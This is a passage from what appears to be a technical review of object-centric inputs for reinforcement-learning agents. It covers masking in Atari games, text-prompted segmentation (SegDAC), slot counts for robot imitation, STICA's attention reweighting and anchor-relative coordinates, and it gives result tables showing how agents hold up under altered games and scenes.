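OCCAM, the masking method used to get the Pong results with a stopped or hidden opponent, removes the entire background. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues tested the same four kinds of mask on other games. One kind, object masks, keeps the objects' appearance, while the other three show only white or shaded boxes. The separate masks for each class of object, which the researchers call planes, resemble Davidson and Lake's.

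On most unaltered games, agents with these inputs did about as well as or better than agents that learned from pixels. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pixel agent scored 3,174 and the masked agents scored between 4,549 and 7,188, even though the masks removed the walls of the maze. The researchers then altered the games without training the agents further.

| Change to the game | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes |
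|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: players change color | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 97 → 97 | 99 → 99 |
| River Raid: new color scheme | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 8,160 → 8,164 | 7,954 → 7,995 |
| Amidar: enemies become pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 449 → 526 | 526 → 108 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 32 → 5 | 33 → 8 |
| River Raid: straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 8,160 → 2,833 | 7,954 → 2,932 |

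*Scores on the original and altered game for a selection of changes. Each column covers three trained agents per game. From Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, rounded.*

Masks almost eliminated the damage from new colors. This result was partly built into the test, because the objects' positions came from the OCAtari library instead of an image-based extractor, and three of the four masks contain no color. The test shows that the policies do not need color, but an extractor that works from images might fail to find the recolored objects.

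Class labels can also introduce a weakness. When the enemies in Amidar were changed to pigs, the agent that used planes lost four fifths of its score, while the pixel agent was almost unaffected. This is probably because the pigs counted as a new class and appeared in a plane that had been empty during training, although the study does not examine this.

Masks did not protect agents from changes in the rules. In Freeway, the agents did far worse when the cars were stopped, even though this makes crossing the road trivial. The cars belong on the object list, so the problem is what the agents learned about them.

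Masking can hurt an agent by hiding something it needs to see. In River Raid, a jet flies along a river and crashes if it touches the bank, but the masks erase the banks because they are not on the object list. Blüml and colleagues explain that this did no harm on the original course because an agent can learn the river by playing. On a straight river, however, the masked agents scored about 2,700 to 2,900, compared with 6,689 for the pixel agent. A DQN agent that learned from pixels improved from 8,987 on the original course to 13,066 on the straight one.

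The masked agents had probably memorized where the banks were, perhaps using the enemies as landmarks, and could not see that the river had changed. The agent that received a list of object properties was not shown the banks either, and it scored 3,063 on the straight river, so all five inputs without banks led to similar scores. This fits the explanation, but the study does not test it directly. A test could add the banks to the masks, or train masked agents on many different rivers to see whether they can still learn to steer.

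### How many objects to let in

Brown and Berseth (2025), in *SegDAC*, let a person choose objects with words. Their system works as follows:

1. A detector called YOLO-World receives a short list of words, such as "robot," "cube" and "background," and draws a box around anything that matches.
2. A fast version of SAM turns each box into a mask.
3. The program averages the image features inside each mask to produce one list of numbers, called a token. It also adds the box's position.
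4. A transformer uses all the tokens, usually between 5 and 25, to choose the robot's action.

The detector and the segmentation model stay fixed while the policy learns from reward. A wrong label does little harm because the segmentation model receives only the detector's box. Wrong labels do more harm in DISCO, whose agents treated a life icon as a fish because of its class.

Brown and Berseth trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, then changed the lighting, camera, colors and textures. SegDAC scored 15 percent higher than earlier methods under easy changes, 66 percent higher under medium ones and 88 percent higher under hard ones. But in the hard version of a task that involves pulling a cube with a tool, SegDAC lost 81 percent of its score when the table changed color.

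Brown and Berseth deliberately include the word "background", which shows the agent something useless for the task. They found that this improved performance under visual changes, and they suggest that it forces the policy to learn to ignore irrelevant parts of the scene. They also tried one shared list of words for all eight tasks, which inevitably contains words that a given task does not need, and found no measurable drop in performance.

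Leaving out tokens hurt performance more. A policy limited to five tokens still did well at pushing a cube but did worse on more complex tasks. In one of these, a humanoid robot has to put an apple in a bowl, and the number of tokens in a single episode ranged from 5 to 21. The limited agent kept pace for 600,000 steps, then fell behind.

Brown and Berseth do not test what happens when the word list omits an important object. Such an object would usually have no token of its own, but the other tokens could still contain some information about it, because the image encoder combines information from across the scene before the program separates it into tokens. They believe this helps their agents finish tasks when an important object briefly disappears from the masks. It is unclear whether this would be enough for an object that never has a token.

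Slot-based extractors need no word list, but someone usually has to choose the number of slots. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) tested how this choice affects robot arms that learn by imitating demonstrations. They compared slots with standard features that describe small patches of the image.

| Representation | Simulation: new distractors | Simulation: new textures | Simulation: new lighting | Real robot: new distractors | Real robot: new textures |
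|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Theia patches | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Slots, trained on ordinary photos | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Slots, trained on robot video | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

*Success rates from Chapin, Machado and colleagues for a selection of methods. Each real-robot figure covers 48 attempts.*

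Slots helped with new textures and lighting, but in simulation they were less reliable when new objects appeared. The extractor had ten slots, and when the scene was crowded, it put parts of distractors in the same slot as the gripper or the object the robot had to move.

Increasing the number of slots to 20 raised success with new distractors from 0.46 to 0.60, but lowered success in ordinary scenes from 0.76 to about 0.61. With only four slots, success with distractors was 0.34. Chapin and colleagues explain that extra slots can hold new objects when they appear, but otherwise split familiar objects into parts, and that the policy has more slots to sort through.

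Slots coped better with distractors in Chapin and colleagues' 2025 study. When the distractors had colors not seen in training, the robot's success rate at pushing a cube fell from 0.69 to 0.55 with slots, and from 0.88 to 0.26 with R3M, which represents the whole image at once. The distractors in that test changed color but did not make the scene more crowded, which may be why success fell less with slots. Only the slot-based method could pick up and position a cube, and no method could place one in a bin.

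### Letting the network weight the objects

A network can learn to give an object little weight instead of removing it. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) propose STICA, a method that does this inside the policy and the value estimate. STICA's world model divides each image into slots and stores the fixed background separately. Another network then gives each slot $k$ a score $p_k$ between 0 and 1 for how likely its object is to matter.

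A transformer normally decides how much to use each slot by computing attention weights $a_k$. STICA multiplies these by the scores, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the token that produces the action, the new weight on slot $k$ is

$$\tilde a_k = \frac{p_k\, a_k}{a_0 + \sum_j p_j\, a_j}$$

where $a_0$ is the weight the token gives to itself. Suppose a goal and an irrelevant cube each have an ordinary weight of 0.4, $a_0$ is 0.2, and the scores are 0.9 for the goal and 0.1 for the cube. The goal's weight rises to 0.60 and the cube's falls to 0.07. The cube stays on the list, so later training can raise its score if it turns out to matter.

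On eight simulated navigation tasks with many objects, STICA averaged 12.4 and DreamerV3 averaged 10.2, over three runs per task. DreamerV3 did better on one of the simplest tasks, by 19.1 to 13.6. When Nishimoto and Matsubara removed parts of STICA on two of the tasks, the object-based world model alone barely improved on an ordinary one. The scores the policy uses to choose objects helped much more, and storing the background separately helped a little.

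The paper calls the scores a measure of causality, but explains that this means dependence between tokens, not causation in the usual sense. An irrelevant object could therefore score highly if it predicts reward. For example, a network trained on the normal game of Pong might well give the opponent's paddle a high score. Nishimoto and Matsubara did not test STICA on altered games of this kind.

### Choosing the object to measure from

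Even with a fixed list, a designer can emphasize one object by measuring the others from it. Derstroff and colleagues call this object the anchor. If object $i$ is at position $p_i$, the agent receives

$$\Delta p_i = R\,(p_i - p_{\text{anchor}})$$

where $R$ rotates the scene so that the anchor always faces the same way. In the Atari games the player's character has no meaningful direction, so the method only subtracts positions. Two scenes that differ only by a shift then give the agent identical input. When the researchers shifted the game on the screen, pixel agents lost 88 percent of their score and a transformer with absolute coordinates lost 50 percent, but the same transformer with relative coordinates lost almost nothing.

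They studied the choice of anchor in a simple game of tag, in which the agent chases one target among five moving distractors.

| Anchor | Catches per game |
|---|---|
| The agent's own character | 22.4 |
| The target | 20.7 |
| A fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| A distractor | 0.7 |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 |

*Results for the transformer over five training runs, from Derstroff and colleagues.*

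When positions are measured from a distractor, the agent still has the information it needs. It could subtract its own relative position from the target's to find the distance between them, but it failed to learn to do so. An irrelevant object can therefore ruin performance by serving as the reference point, even when every object on the list is correct.

When its own character was the anchor, the agent caught the target equally often with zero, one, five or ten distractors. The list labeled the target and the distractors as different types, an advantage many agents lack. The result shows that an agent can ignore extra objects when its input identifies them.

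The right anchor also depends on the task. In a simulated game of table football, where the agent controls eleven figures, the researchers used the ball as the anchor. They played these agents against versions that used absolute coordinates, and the versions with absolute coordinates scored 73 of the 50,000 goals.

Derstroff and colleagues choose each anchor by hand and assume a perfect extractor. The extractor has to find the anchor in every frame, because no other object has coordinates without it. That would be hard for a model like SAM 3, which often missed the landing platform for several frames in a row.
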